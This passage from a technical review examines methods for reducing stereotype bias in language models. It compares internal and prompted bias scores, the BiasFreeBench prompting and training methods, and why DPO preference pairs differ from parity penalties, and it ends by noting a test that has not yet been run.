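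The gender result is strong evidence that stereotypes persist, but it gives little indication of what happens to the answers when training lowers the internal score. A correlation across occupations measures whether the pattern of bias stays the same, not how large the bias is. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22.0 per cent internally and 9.9 per cent with a plain question, so it more than halved while the pattern remained. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead changed the bias of an embedding and looked for a matching change in the application.

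The tables of Sivakumar and colleagues allow a rough version of that second comparison, because they include two models before and after instruction tuning. The figures are average bias in per cent:

| | Internal | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 40.9 | 29.1 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 34.1 | unclear | 29.2 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 30.9 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
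| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

(The missing entry is 27.8 in the paper, but that whole row is identical to the one for Llama 3 8B, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

In both models, instruction tuning lowered internal bias, but prompted bias rose. This may be partly because the base models answer less accurately, and a model that guesses more often looks less biased. That doesn't explain the result for Falcon with examples, where the base model was both more accurate and slightly less biased. Two models are a small sample, and some of these differences are only about a point, but they are a reason not to assume that the two kinds of score fall together.

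A prompt can also change a model's bias without changing its weights. When Sivakumar and colleagues put a sentence asserting the opposite stereotype before each question, the average bias in Llama 3 8B fell from 27.8 to 18.1 per cent and the correlation became −0.62. With Falcon the correlation stayed at 0.87. None of the prompts they tried worked on every model, so they recommend making the underlying model fairer. They describe their findings as correlations and make no claim about cause.

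### Scoring the answers themselves

The most direct test is to read what the model writes. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, did this for eight methods and seven models. Four methods are prompts:

- Self-Awareness adds a warning about bias to the question.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to check its answer and give a new one.
- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question first.
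- Chain-of-thought prompting asks for step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias.

The other four methods change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains on anti-stereotypical replies, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply. Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The task vector method trains a biased copy of the model, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. None of the eight methods uses a projection, distance or log-probability penalty.

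The models were four instruction-tuned ones (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model), two reasoning models (Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), and GPT-4o mini, which received only the prompts. The Bias-Free Score is the percentage of answers that a majority of automatic judges rated as free of stereotypes. One test, BBQ, asks questions that the context does not answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user who share an office is the productive one. The other, FairMT-Bench, scores the last reply of a five-turn conversation. Human checkers agreed with the judges on all the sampled answers for BBQ and 94 per cent of those for FairMT-Bench.

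Averaging the published scores over the four instruction-tuned models that went through all eight methods gives this ranking:

| | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Chain of thought | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| Self-Help | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Self-Reflection | 75.5 | 86.5 |
| Self-Awareness | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0 | 73.8 |
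| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 |

Prompting did better than training on average. The only training method with comparable results, the task vector, lowered Llama's accuracy by 22.6 points on reading questions and 34 points on a test of cause and effect. DPO and supervised fine-tuning changed these scores by two points at most, but they also had little effect on bias. Prompting worked better in larger versions of Qwen2.5, while the training methods worked about as well as they did in smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of instructions.

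The methods aren't compared on quite equal terms. The prompts instruct the model to avoid bias during the test, whereas supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the task vector learned from StereoSet. In one StereoSet example, the better reply to a remark about a physicist is that she is a young woman with perfect vision. Training on such examples teaches a model to reverse a stereotype rather than to point out that the question has no answer.

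This score also conflicts with the goal of the penalties. The BBQ prompts name the two people and ask the model to choose one. A model that follows the instruction and has no preference picks the stereotyped answer half the time, so its Bias-Free Score is 50. A parity penalty aims for this behaviour. Six of the seven untreated models scored between 44 and 54, either because they had hardly any preference or because they may have had strong bias on some questions and the reverse on others. A penalty that worked perfectly might therefore show no improvement on BBQ. A model that always chose the person the stereotype disfavours would score 100, although it would be badly overcorrected by the standard of the penalties.

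Scores for whole answers can also miss bias. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mentioned women more often but still described them differently from men.

### Training on preferences instead of parity

Preference optimisation is now a common way to train against bias. *Self-Debias* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2021 method of the same name, lists several variants. An early one is *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024). Allam wrote prompts about gender, race and religion, each with a biased and an unbiased reply, and used GPT-4 to extend the set to more than 1,100 entries.

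Let y_w be the preferred reply and y_l the other one. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log ratio of their probabilities, compared with a frozen copy of the original model:

Δ = log [ P(y_w) / P(y_l) ] − log [ P₀(y_w) / P₀(y_l) ]

The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β determines how strongly training keeps the model close to its frozen copy. This loss falls whenever the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the other. The log-probability penalty |r| reaches its minimum of zero when two words are equally probable, but the DPO loss has no minimum at equality. It continues to favour the preferred reply past that point, with a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero.

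DPO is therefore a poor tool for teaching indifference. Suppose a model gives "she" four times the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that", and a developer includes the two words as a preference pair once in each order. The combined loss is

−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

which is lowest at Δ = 0. At that point the odds are still four to one. Balanced preferences preserve the original model's stereotype, while a parity penalty would bring the odds to one to one.

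DPO can reward a third option. One of Allam's prompts asks the model to fill in "he" or "she" in a sentence about a nurse. The preferred reply says the pronoun cannot be determined, and the rejected reply chooses "she" because nurses are usually women. A penalty on "he" and "she" cannot express this preference. DPO also needs no list of paired words, but someone has to judge every pair of replies, and those judgements can be as debatable as a word list.

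Allam trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, and tried several variants of the loss. The best was IPO, which minimises (Δ − 1/(2β))² and so stops increasing Δ once it reaches 1/(2β), or 50 with the chosen β of 0.01. If the log-probabilities are summed over all the tokens of a reply, the preferred reply's probability relative to the other's must grow by a factor of e^50 to reach that target. Training ran for five epochs at a low learning rate and probably stopped far short of that.

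Accuracy on BBQ rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and the toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.17 to 0.11. On BOLD, which measures toxicity in open-ended text, the score rose from 0.0144 to 0.0164 for race and from 0.0469 to 0.0613 for religion, although Allam writes that the trained model beat the original on all benchmarks. Allam also used BBQ to choose the loss and β, so the improvement on that benchmark is probably somewhat inflated.

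Preference data made for one task may not work well for another. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) followed Allam's method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had the model rewrite biased Chinese sentences. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human rewrite, was 0.223, barely above the original model's 0.218. DPO on preference pairs made for the task scored 0.286. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor result to a mismatch between Allam's data and their task, though BLEU is at best an indirect measure of bias. In *BiasFreeBench*, by contrast, DPO on gender examples alone did about as well across nine types of bias as DPO on all the examples.

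### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested any of the three penalties on an instruction-tuned model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work uses related losses or older models. Qin and colleagues trained a 2023 chat model with a loss similar but not identical to the log-probability penalty, and scored its probabilities instead of its answers. Lan and colleagues tested models up to Llama-2, using a loss that equalises whole distributions. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models towards real occupational shares, and also measured the result in the models' probabilities.

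*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares probabilities with generated text. It trains a model to produce a token such as "Male" with a chosen probability, for instance one that matches British statistics, and the model then generates the rest of the answer based on that token. The token's probability closely matched the share of male answers the model generated.

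That agreement depends on the design, in which a single token determines the gender of the whole answer. Ordinary replies often have no such token. A model asked for a story about a nurse can establish the character's gender with a name or a description, and a penalty that equalises "she" and "he" has no direct effect on either. A model that reasons before it answers may determine the gender during that reasoning. To find out whether a penalty changes such answers, someone would have to train a current model on the same text with and without the penalty and compare what the two versions write.
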